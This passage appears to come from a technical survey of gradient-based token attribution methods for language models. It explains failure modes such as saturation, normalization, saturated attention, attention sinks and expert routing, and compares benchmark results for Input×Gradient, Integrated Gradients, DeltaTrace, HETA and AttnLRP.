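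Nikankin and colleagues trace indirect influence by selecting reasoning steps, without multiplying scores. They start at the last step needed for the answer and keep the earlier steps that account for a chosen fraction of the total influence on it. They repeat this for each kept step, so a step can be included for its influence on another kept step. They start with a fraction of 0.1 and raise it until the kept steps are enough for the model to answer correctly.

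Then they try to remove the remaining steps one at a time, starting with those that have the lowest average influence on later steps. They keep a removal only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened reasoning remains reasonably probable under the model. The steps left at the end are the core of the reasoning, and a smaller core suggests a better ranking.

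They compared the gradient ranking with a random order and with a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read only the text. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the steps the model needed to reach its answer, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Problems and ranking | GPT-OSS 20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
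| HARP, Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| HARP, gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| MATH-500, gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |

The gradient ranking gave a smaller core than the random order in nine of ten cases, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and a larger one for OLMo 3 on HARP. Both gave clearly smaller cores than Gemini's ranking in every case. Gradients therefore provide some information about which steps matter, but finding the core depends mostly on the repeated removals. The random procedure had an advantage, however, because it skipped the initial selection and could try removing every step, which also made it slower.

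Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the MATH-500 experiment with Input×Gradient and with a five-point version of Integrated Gradients, which used the average embedding of the reasoning tokens as its reference. The three methods gave similar results. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the core was 27.8% with the plain gradient, 29.2% with Input×Gradient and 26.1% with Integrated Gradients, compared with 30.0% for a random order. The researchers kept the plain gradient because Integrated Gradients took much more computation for a small gain. The methods' maps could still differ, because the procedure tests every removal before accepting it and so can correct many of a ranking's mistakes. Even a random order came within four points of the best method here.

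## Where a single slope misjudges a token

Adding scores over steps or multiplying them along paths cannot correct errors in the individual scores. Input×Gradient uses slopes at the actual input to estimate the effect of removing a whole token, which is a large change. In some parts of a transformer, slopes change greatly over that distance, so the estimate fails there in predictable ways. Each correction either measures the slope over a longer distance or changes how the backward pass treats certain layers.

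### Saturation

The following function rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU receives −1 at x = 2 and outputs 0, so f is 1 and its slope is 0. Gradient saliency is therefore 0, and so is Input×Gradient, since 2 × 0 = 0. Both scores are 0 even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. This failure is called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly doesn't change f.

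Integrated Gradients handles this case correctly because it averages the slope along the path from a reference to the input. With a zero reference, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1. The method requires a forward and backward pass for each point evaluated on the path, at every generation step.

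Repetition in a prompt can have the same effect. Suppose two tokens a and b state the same fact, each has the value 1, and the target score is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Input×Gradient gives both tokens 0. This is correct for deleting either token alone, because the other keeps the score at 1. Deleting both lowers the score by 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes half of that drop to each token. Using Integrated Gradients as a correction therefore also changes what is measured, from the effect of deleting one token to that token's share of the effect of deleting them all.

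### Secant slopes: DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, gets the same answer without a path. It runs the model on the real prompt and on a reference prompt in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the tokens to be explained. The response stays the same in both runs. The backward pass then replaces the ordinary slope at each operation with a secant slope, the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

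secant slope = (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Here a is the operation's input and h is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the real and reference runs. In the saturation example, with x = 0 as the reference, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its secant slope is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so the slope from x to f is also 0.5. Multiplying this slope by 2, the change in x, gives 1.

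Products need a separate rule because both factors can change. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. The slopes at the real input give an estimate of 0.6 × 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, which is too high because it includes the joint part of the change, 0.6 × 2, twice. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2.

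Liang and colleagues derive similar rules for softmax, normalization and a form of linear attention. Each rule accounts for the whole change in its operation's output between the two runs, so the token scores sum to the change in the response's log-probability.

The split between tokens is still partly a convention. If x, y and z all go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each a third of the product xyz. DeltaTrace gives x and y a quarter each and z a half if the network multiplies x and y first. DeltaTrace can therefore produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

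Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B on 13 tasks with 1,243 examples in total. It had the lowest RISE on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The table compares its RISE with that of FlashTrace, the span-based method, and AttnLRP, a modified form of Input×Gradient:

| Task | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
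| Variable tracking, one chain of ten | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| Retrieving eight values of one key | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Retrieving the values of eight keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that ask about several keys. The deletion test also suits DeltaTrace unusually well, because both replace tokens with end-of-sequence tokens and score the full response.

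The recovery tests don't share that advantage. On the six retrieval tasks, DeltaTrace's top tenth of tokens contained 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace's. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, DeltaTrace found all the supporting sentences in 85.4% of examples, slightly behind AttnLRP's 87.5%. The baselines didn't include Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients, so the size of the improvement over them is unknown.

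The computation takes two forward passes and one modified backward pass for a whole response. Running 16 examples took 11.4 seconds and 18.8 gigabytes of peak memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace. The harder part is programming it, since each type of operation needs its own backward rule. Scoring each generated token separately also requires a backward pass for each one.

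### Second derivatives: HETA

A different remedy is to measure how fast the slope itself changes. The second-order Taylor expansion adds a curvature term to the linear approximation:

F(e + δ) ≈ F(e) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* argues that curvature can reveal influence where the gradient vanishes. This is true at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero but the function curves upwards on both sides. Curvature doesn't help in the saturation example, because the function is flat around x = 2, so its second derivative is also 0.

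Smooth functions have a similar problem. One of the HETA paper's examples is log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU. Raising z from −5 to 5 raises the output by 5, but the slope at −5 predicts a rise of only 0.07. Adding the curvature term increases the prediction only to 0.40, because deep in a flat region the curvature is nearly as small as the slope.

The same paper gives a case in which Integrated Gradients also returns zero. The function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), and the path runs from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so the ReLU stays off throughout. The output is 0 at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. A badly chosen reference causes this, which is a different problem from a gradient that misses a real difference.

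HETA's final score for token i combines three quantities:

score_i = M_i (βS_i + γI_i)

M_i measures how much the token contributes, through attention, to the position that makes the prediction. S_i is the size of the curvature at the token, which the method estimates by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. I_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default. The formula has no gradient term, and S_i doesn't depend on how far the embedding is from a reference, so HETA is a separate importance score and not a second-order version of Input×Gradient. Its scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

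In one test, the researchers overwrote what each highly ranked token contributed to the final position and measured the fall in the target's log-probability. The rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for plain token gradients with GPT-J, and 0.75 and 0.40 with Llama 3.1 70B.

Curvature probably explains only part of HETA's results, since the method's masking term already measures the effect of an intervention on each token. In three ablation variants that all used the attention factor, the faithfulness error was 0.254 with curvature, 0.179 with masking and 0.108 with both. Adding curvature to masking therefore reduced the error, though curvature was less effective than masking when only one was used.

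Some of the paper's other figures are hard to accept. Its measure of agreement with labelled evidence is defined so that it cannot exceed 1, but HETA scores up to 5.10 on it. The paper also reports a running time of 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on a 6-billion-parameter model, or under half a second per text. Masking every token in turn would take an A100 graphics card at least five seconds per text, so the reported time probably omits that step or approximates it.

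At 2,048 tokens, the reported time rises to 1,230 seconds per 1,000 texts. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the text into overlapping windows cuts this to 580 seconds but lowers AOPC from 0.58 to 0.55. Windows can miss the influence of distant tokens, which matters most in the long texts that need windows.

### Normalization

Most transformers rescale the running vector before each block reads it. In its simplest form, the layer divides the vector by its length, y = x/‖x‖. At x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is (0.6, 0.8). If the target score is the first output entry, the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and Input×Gradient gives

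3 × 0.128 + 4 × (−0.096) = 0.384 − 0.384 = 0

The total is zero for every target score computed from y, because Input×Gradient measures the slope in the direction of x, and moving in that direction changes the length of x but not y. In the bias-free ReLU networks described earlier, by contrast, doubling the input doubled the output, and the scores summed to the output.

Real normalization layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that the fraction of the total score that survives such a layer is

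ε / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that is about one part in 100,000.

Scores for a whole model are not all zero, because residual connections carry each vector around the block and add the block's output to it. Suppose x is (3, 4), and a block receives the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8) and outputs (2, 0). The sum is (5, 4), and the target is its first entry after a final normalization, 0.78. Doubling x would leave the block's output unchanged but make it a smaller part of the sum. The Input×Gradient score for x is therefore −0.12, the slope of the target as x is scaled up while the block's output stays fixed.

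Models such as Llama normalize the token embedding before the first block and add no position vector to it. The normalized input to that block therefore depends only on the embedding's direction, and it contributes almost nothing to the token's Input×Gradient score. The score comes from later blocks, where the embedding's length affects its share of the running vector. BERT normalizes its embeddings with no residual connection around that step, so the score is practically zero for every token if an analyst takes the dot product before the normalization, using the full input vector with its position information.

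Integrated Gradients is complete here in theory, but a zero reference makes it hard to compute. With the same ε and variance, the normalized vector reaches 95% of its final size within the first 1% of the path, so a sum over 50 equally spaced points, starting at 2%, captures only about 3% of the change. A reference made of real tokens avoids this extreme case.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, a correction that needs much less computation. With the divisor fixed at 5, the gradient in the first example becomes (0.2, 0) and the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, equal to the output. In PyTorch, this takes one call to `detach`, which stops gradients from passing through a chosen quantity. Ali and colleagues also treat attention weights as constants, then run ordinary Input×Gradient.

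They tested the changes on seven text classification datasets. Starting from a text made up of unknown-word tokens, they restored the real tokens from highest score to lowest and recorded the probability of the correct class. A larger area under this curve is better. The averages over the seven datasets are:

| Method | Average area |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.553 |
| Plain Input×Gradient | 0.709 |
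| Constant attention weights | 0.721 |
| Constant divisor in normalization | 0.763 |
| Both | 0.770 |

The combined method beat plain Input×Gradient on every dataset, and most of the gain came from normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowered the result on one of the two film-review datasets. All of these models were classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the changes would help with generated text.

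The correction adds no running time and can save some, because the backward pass has less to compute. The corrected scores have the right total, but they leave out any real effect that works by changing the vector's length. In the first example, setting the 4 to zero would shorten the vector and raise the first output entry from 0.6 to 1, so the true effect of the 4 is −0.4. The ordinary gradient gives the 4 a score of −0.384, while the constant divisor gives it 0.

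### Saturated attention

An attention head compares the current position with each earlier one to get a matching score, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the value vectors. A token can affect the result through its value vector or through the matching scores.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage names the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which name to use. We can model this with one head. Let v be the information at Shakespeare's name and w the information in the phrase, with both equal to 1 when present and 0 when missing. The head's weight on the name and its output are

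p = 1 / (1 + exp(−8w)) and F = p · v

With the phrase, p is 0.9997, and without it p is 0.5. Removing the phrase would therefore halve the output. But the slope of p with respect to the matching score is p(1 − p), or about 0.0003, so Input×Gradient gives the phrase almost nothing:

| Method | Phrase | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Setting each input to zero separately | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.003 | 1.00 |
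| Constant attention weights | 0 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| DeltaTrace rules | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last two rows use a zero reference. Holding the attention weights constant reduces the phrase's score to zero, so this correction makes the problem slightly worse. Integrated Gradients and the DeltaTrace rules both give the phrase some credit, and each method's scores sum to the output, but one gives the phrase almost three times as much credit as the other. The first row sums to 1.5 because the two removals overlap.

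The problem is worst for attention heads that concentrate on a few tokens. Heads that spread their attention more evenly have larger slopes, so Input×Gradient gives more credit to the words that determine where they attend.

### Paths that cancel

Slopes can also vanish because two routes through the network work against each other. The saturation function from the start of this section can be written another way:

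f(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2, the direct route has a slope of +1 and the route through the ReLU has a slope of −1. Backpropagation adds them and gets 0, because small changes in x leave the output unchanged. Lowering x to 0 reduces the direct route's contribution by 2 but raises the ReLU route's by only 1, since the ReLU switches off at x = 1, so the output falls by 1.

If both routes were linear with equal and opposite slopes, they would cancel over any distance, and a score of 0 would be correct. A gradient at one point can't distinguish that case from the ReLU case. Taking a norm doesn't help, because backpropagation adds the routes' gradients first. DeltaTrace can distinguish the cases because it uses the secant slope. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the ReLU's secant slope is 0.5, so the combined slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the score is again 1.

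### Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights have to sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. Many heads put this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Such a token can get a high attribution score without carrying any content.

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens. The start-of-text marker has a matching score of 2.2 and a value of 0, while a content word has a matching score of 0 and a value of 1. The word gets a weight of 0.10, so the output is 0.10. Input×Gradient assigns +0.10 to the word's value and −0.20 to the marker's matching score. The marker therefore gets the larger attribution in absolute size, although its value adds nothing to the output.

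The marker does have an influence, since lowering its matching score to zero would raise the word's weight to 0.5. A high attribution score for the marker is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the marker's content mattered. Nguyen describes the start-of-text marker, which scored highly in the question-answering experiment, as an attention sink. That experiment used Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, so the marker's share could be quite different with Input×Gradient.

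Leaving the marker out of the map has no drawback if the analyst does it before rescaling the scores. With Integrated Gradients or DeltaTrace, the analyst can also keep the marker unchanged in the reference, which gives it a score of 0. Holding attention weights constant also gives the marker a score of 0 in the toy example, but it hides words like "the author of the play".

### Relevance propagation as a changed backward pass

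The method of Ali and colleagues belongs to a family called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then divides those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. The aim is to keep the total the same at every layer. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed to the sum:

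R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

R_j is the share that output j has received, z_j is the value of that output, and x_i w_ij is the part of z_j that came from input i.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, show that the same scores come from Input×Gradient with a few altered slopes. The documentation of LXT, an open-source toolbox for these methods, works through the case of an activation function in LXT's *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass uses the function's output divided by its input instead of its derivative. For SiLU, a common activation function, that ratio is

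SiLU(x) / x

SiLU outputs 0 when its input is 0, so the ratio is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the actual point. This is a secant slope like DeltaTrace's, except that every layer uses zero as its reference instead of a value from a second run. It can differ greatly from the derivative. SiLU has its minimum near x = −1.28, where the derivative is 0 but the output is −0.28. Input×Gradient therefore passes nothing back through the function there, while the ratio passes back the full −0.28.

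AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines four rules:

| Part of the model | Slope in AttnLRP's backward pass |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Output divided by input |
| Normalization | Ordinary slope with the divisor held constant |
| Product of two changing quantities | Half the ordinary slope for each factor |
| Softmax | Ordinary slope |

AttnLRP halves the slopes to correct a double count. If a product is 0.5 × 4 = 2, plain Input×Gradient gives each factor a score of 2, for a total of 4, while AttnLRP gives each factor 1. Unlike Ali and colleagues' method, AttnLRP also assigns some of the score to the words that determine the attention weights.

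AttnLRP still uses the ordinary slope for the softmax, so saturated attention remains a problem. In the Shakespeare example, it gives the name 0.50 and the phrase 0.001, leaving the other half of the output unattributed. Arras and colleagues justify such a loss by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP also gives 0 for the saturation function at x = 2, because the ReLU's output there is 0 and so is the ratio. The function's output of 1 comes entirely from the constant in its formula, which AttnLRP doesn't credit to any token.

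These methods need only one backward pass per target score and changes to only a few types of layer. The evidence that they improve on plain Input×Gradient is fairly strong. For example, AttnLRP far outscored Input×Gradient in the film-review test by Achtibat and colleagues.

Arora and colleagues used AttnLRP to rank components inside models. Its rankings resembled those from direct interventions and from their own trained method. The weaker gradient methods differed from the trained method mainly in how they ranked the feed-forward blocks. They describe two related methods, RelP and GIM, as further versions of Input×Gradient with modified backward operations. The rankings cover internal components, so they support the modified rules for input tokens only indirectly.

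AttnLRP did less well on long responses. Its RISE score, where lower is better, was higher than DeltaTrace's on 12 of the 13 tasks that Liang and colleagues tested, and higher than FlashTrace's on all 13. Better slopes inside each layer may not be enough to explain a long response, because the explanation also depends on the choice of target and the influence that passes through earlier output.

Arras and colleagues describe a trade-off between LRP and plain gradients. LRP divides up the output score itself, but it has to treat parts of the model as linear. Plain gradients need no such simplification, but they describe only the effect of small changes. The ordinary backward pass is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to measure that effect.

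### Routing between experts

Mixture-of-experts models contain a step with no useful slope. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores the available experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The model combines their outputs with weights that vary smoothly, but the choice of experts changes in jumps.

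Integrated Gradients misses the part of a change in output that comes from a jump. Suppose expert A computes F = x when x is below 1, and expert B computes F = x + 2 when x is 1 or more. The output is 4 at x = 2 and 0 at the zero reference. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 1 = 2. The other 2 comes from the jump, and using more integration steps won't recover it.

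Nguyen tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. In one version, the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the choice that the router had made for the real input, so only the smooth weights could change. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual difference in target score, as a percentage of that difference. Its median was:

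| Points on the path | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, the error didn't fall steadily as the number of points increased. It was 56% with 20 points and more than twice that with 50. Freezing the routing lowered the error for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200. Smaller trials on two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern. On a linear model, where the right answer is known, the same code was accurate to within 0.001%, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

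Routing doesn't explain the remaining 17%. Another source of error could be the sharp change that normalization causes near zero, since Nguyen used a zero reference, but the experiment didn't test this.

Freezing the routing adds little overhead, since the program only has to store the router's choices, but it changes what the scores explain. In the toy function, keeping expert B throughout raises the reference output from 0 to 2. The scores then match the new difference of 2 but leave out x's effect on the choice of expert, which accounted for half of the original difference.

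Plain Input×Gradient always leaves out the effect of sending a token to a different expert. It uses the gradient only at the real input, where a tiny change almost never alters the router's choice. Its scores don't have the instability that Nguyen observed along the path, but a word that matters mainly because it changes which expert a token goes to can get a score near zero. DeltaTrace has no published rule for this kind of router.

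A large completeness error doesn't necessarily mean the token ranking is poor. Nguyen's rankings beat random ones for 91% of target tokens when the test deleted the top-scored tokens, and for 78% when it started from a blank input and restored them. The rank correlation between the completeness error and the advantage over random was only −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for restoration.

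## Deletion tests on generative language models

Saturation, normalization and cancelling paths can make gradients misleading. Deletion tests on real models can measure how often this happens, but their results conflict. In one benchmark, gradient saliency and Input×Gradient both beat a random ranking by a wide margin on every model and dataset. In another, which deletes tokens at random with probabilities based on their attribution scores, the two methods sometimes do no better than random.

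### Removing the top tokens outright

The favourable results come from Liu and colleagues, who tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. IWSLT2017 pairs German text from TED talks with English translations. They zeroed the embeddings of up to 20% of the tokens and measured AOPC for the last word (the combined fall in its log-probability, with more negative figures better). In each cell, the first figure is for LAMBADA and the second for translation:

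| Model | Random | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.26 / −0.30 | −1.30 / −1.06 | −1.28 / −1.04 | −1.19 / −1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.23 / −0.19 | −1.16 / −0.78 | −1.12 / −0.77 | −0.69 / −0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −0.35 / −0.25 | −1.68 / −1.24 | −1.72 / −1.35 | −1.71 / −1.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.29 / −0.20 | −1.34 / −1.01 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.39 / −1.12 |
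| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 / −0.41 | −1.64 / −1.30 | −1.56 / −1.36 | −0.69 / −0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.29 / −0.18 | −1.78 / −1.06 | −1.70 / −1.17 | −1.50 / −1.34 |

Input×Gradient's figures were 3.3 to 6.5 times the random ones, and saliency's were 3.2 to 6.1 times. Each method did better in six of the twelve comparisons. Liu and colleagues' scores for the whole output distribution significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve, but by no more than 0.16.

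Integrated Gradients needed 20 gradient computations per passage and gained little from them. Input×Gradient came within 0.01 of it in five comparisons, beat it in six, and did clearly worse only on Gemma 3 4B's translations. Integrated Gradients had little advantage even though its path starts from the same zero vectors that the test uses as replacements, which might have been expected to help it. Liu and colleagues examined one example to find the cause and saw that gradients near the zero end of the path were very large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, regardless of the tokens' meaning. They attributed this to attention sinks.

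The version of Input×Gradient tested here uses the L2 norm, which is unsigned, instead of the dot product. It can therefore give a high rank to a token that makes the correct word less likely. Deleting that token should raise the word's log-probability, so the signed dot product could score quite differently in this test.

### Soft deletion and its bias

Two years earlier, Zhao and Shan (2024) had found Input×Gradient much less reliable in *ReAGent*. They used a softer form of deletion, which rescales each attribution score s_i to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. To test sufficiency, they kept each entry of a token's embedding with probability s_i and otherwise set it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, they set each entry to zero with probability s_i. This method avoids deleting whole words and uses all the scores instead of only the top few.

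The test then compares the model's next-token distributions before and after the damage. Zhao and Shan had first considered the fall in the generated token's probability, but the damage often drove that probability almost to zero. They chose the Hellinger distance instead:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √(Σ_v (√p_v − √q_v)²)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If H₀ is the distance caused by setting every embedding to zero, the two scores are

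Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀ and Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both. For example, when H₀ is 0.8, both scores are 0.75 if the distance is 0.2 for the text that keeps high-scored tokens and 0.6 for the text that loses them.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In LongRA, the model has to produce a word related to an earlier one, such as "Nashville" after "Tennessee", despite a distracting sentence in between. TellMeWhy asks why a character in a short story did something, and WikiBio asks for the continuation of a biography. The table gives the logarithm of each method's score divided by the random score, so 0 means no better than random:

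| Task | Input×Gradient: Soft-NS | Input×Gradient: Soft-NC | ReAGent: Soft-NS | ReAGent: Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRA | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 5.40 |
| TellMeWhy | −0.22 | 1.46 | 1.02 | 4.50 |
| WikiBio | −0.08 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.98 |

ReAGent repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words proposed by another language model, RoBERTa, and raises the scores of the replaced tokens when the target's probability falls. In the paper that introduced it, ReAGent outperformed seven established methods on almost every average, while Input×Gradient was close to random on sufficiency.

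Huang and Chan later showed that these scores depend partly on how many words the test keeps. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the attribution scores, which varies greatly between methods. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, the sum was 19 for Input×Gradient, 21 for saliency and 80 for random scores. Random scores got the highest Soft-NS (0.132, compared with 0.086 and 0.087), as expected given that they keep about four times as much of the review. Input×Gradient's poor sufficiency results in 2024 may therefore reflect the size of its attribution scores more than their accuracy.

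### Comparing methods at the same rate

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the mean score over the m tokens equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

The power changes the sizes of the scores but not their order. Suppose methods A and B score a four-token prompt, and the test sets π to 0.25:

| Scores | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Expected number kept |
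|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original (mean already 0.25) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B, original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| B, corrected (α ≈ 3.17) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1 |

B no longer gains from keeping more text, but the sizes of the scores still affect how often each token is kept. Both methods rank token 1 first, yet A keeps it 81% of the time and B only 49%.

Huang and Chan also make one random draw per token, whereas Zhao and Shan blank individual entries of the token's embedding. Every damaged input is therefore missing whole tokens, as in ordinary deletion, and the test is soft only because it averages over 15 random draws. Huang and Chan repeat this for π from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

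They used five datasets: two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), TellMeWhy and WikiBio. For the first three they scored the label word, and for the last two every fifth generated token. The averages over the five datasets, with higher better, were:

| Model and measure | Random | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
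| Llama 3.1 8B, sufficiency | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Mistral 7B, sufficiency | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.454 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sufficiency | 0.510 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.919 |
| Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comprehensiveness | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.420 |

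Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, multiplies gradients inside the attention blocks by a measure of how closely each token's key matches the head's query. For each model and dataset, they chose the number of layers that scored best, which gave the method some advantage.

On sufficiency, saliency and Input×Gradient did clearly better than random with all three models. On comprehensiveness, both did better than random with Llama 8B but slightly worse with Mistral. With Llama 70B, saliency was just above random and Input×Gradient just below. Gaps of less than 0.01 are too small to show that either method is better or worse than random.

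The results also varied widely between datasets. On Mistral, both gradient methods scored higher than random on comprehensiveness for three datasets and lower on SST2 and WikiBio. On Llama 8B, much of their lead came from BoolQ, where every method scored above 1.5. Soft-NC exceeds 1 when a damaged prompt shifts the prediction further than a blank one. Without BoolQ, the averages were 0.543 for saliency, 0.549 for Input×Gradient and 0.502 for random, and both gradient methods scored slightly lower than random on the two sets of film reviews.

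Most methods beat random only when π, the share of text kept for sufficiency or removed for comprehensiveness, was above one half. In the curves for SST2 with Llama 8B, the advantage on sufficiency appeared mainly when the test kept 50% to 65% of the text. On comprehensiveness, some methods began to beat random when about 60% was removed. Huang and Chan leave open whether the model needs that much context to do the task or the methods misrank the top tokens. Either way, the results give little support to the common practice of reading only the five or ten brightest words on a saliency map.

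ReAGent no longer led in the new test. It scored below Input×Gradient on sufficiency for both smaller models, and close to random on comprehensiveness. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 replacement steps to save time, while the original experiments took more than 100 on average, so these scores may understate its performance.

### Why the results differ

The two benchmarks disagree most when few tokens are removed. Liu and colleagues removed at most 20% of the tokens and found a large advantage over a random baseline, while Huang and Chan's curves for film reviews show little advantage in that range.

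Hard deletion always removes the top tokens, while soft deletion may keep them. In the four-token example at π = 0.25, the soft comprehensiveness test removes token 1 only 49% of the time if it uses B's scores, whereas hard deletion of one token in four would remove it every time. A method that ranks tokens well but gives them fairly even scores therefore does worse in the soft test.

Huang and Chan also ran hard tests on the three classification datasets. For the deletion test, they removed tokens in steps of 5% and measured how often the model's label changed. For the insertion test, they restored tokens from the top of the ranking. A good ranking produces many label changes in the deletion test and few wrong labels in the insertion test.

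| Test | Random | Saliency | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, deletion (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| Mistral, deletion (higher is better) | 0.238 | 0.259 | 0.260 |
| Llama 8B, insertion (lower is better) | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Mistral, insertion (lower is better) | 0.224 | 0.140 | 0.143 |

Both gradient methods now beat random on Mistral as well. The choice of datasets explains more of this change than the harder form of deletion does. These tests leave out WikiBio, where the two methods had done worst. On the same three datasets, they also beat random in the soft comprehensiveness test, with averages of 0.454 for saliency and 0.457 for Input×Gradient, compared with 0.430 for random. On SST2, they lost to random in the soft test on Mistral and narrowly lose in the hard deletion test too.

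The task probably matters because it affects how widely the evidence is spread through the text. The last word of a LAMBADA passage or a translation often depends on a few earlier words, so removing the right 5% can ruin the prediction. A film review usually expresses its opinion many times, so a model can still classify it after losing the strongest phrases. The hard deletion results fit this explanation. On BoolQ, where one fact in the passage may settle the answer, Input×Gradient scored 0.296 on Llama 8B, against 0.229 for random. On IMDb, it scored 0.193, against 0.177 for random.

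The tests also differ in how many predictions they cover and what they measure. Liu and colleagues explain one token and measure that token's log-probability. On WikiBio, Huang and Chan average over every fifth token and count any shift in the output distribution, including shifts between alternatives that the model didn't choose. A score computed for the chosen token can miss those shifts. This could help explain the gradient methods' poor result on WikiBio with Mistral, but they beat random on the same task with both Llama models.

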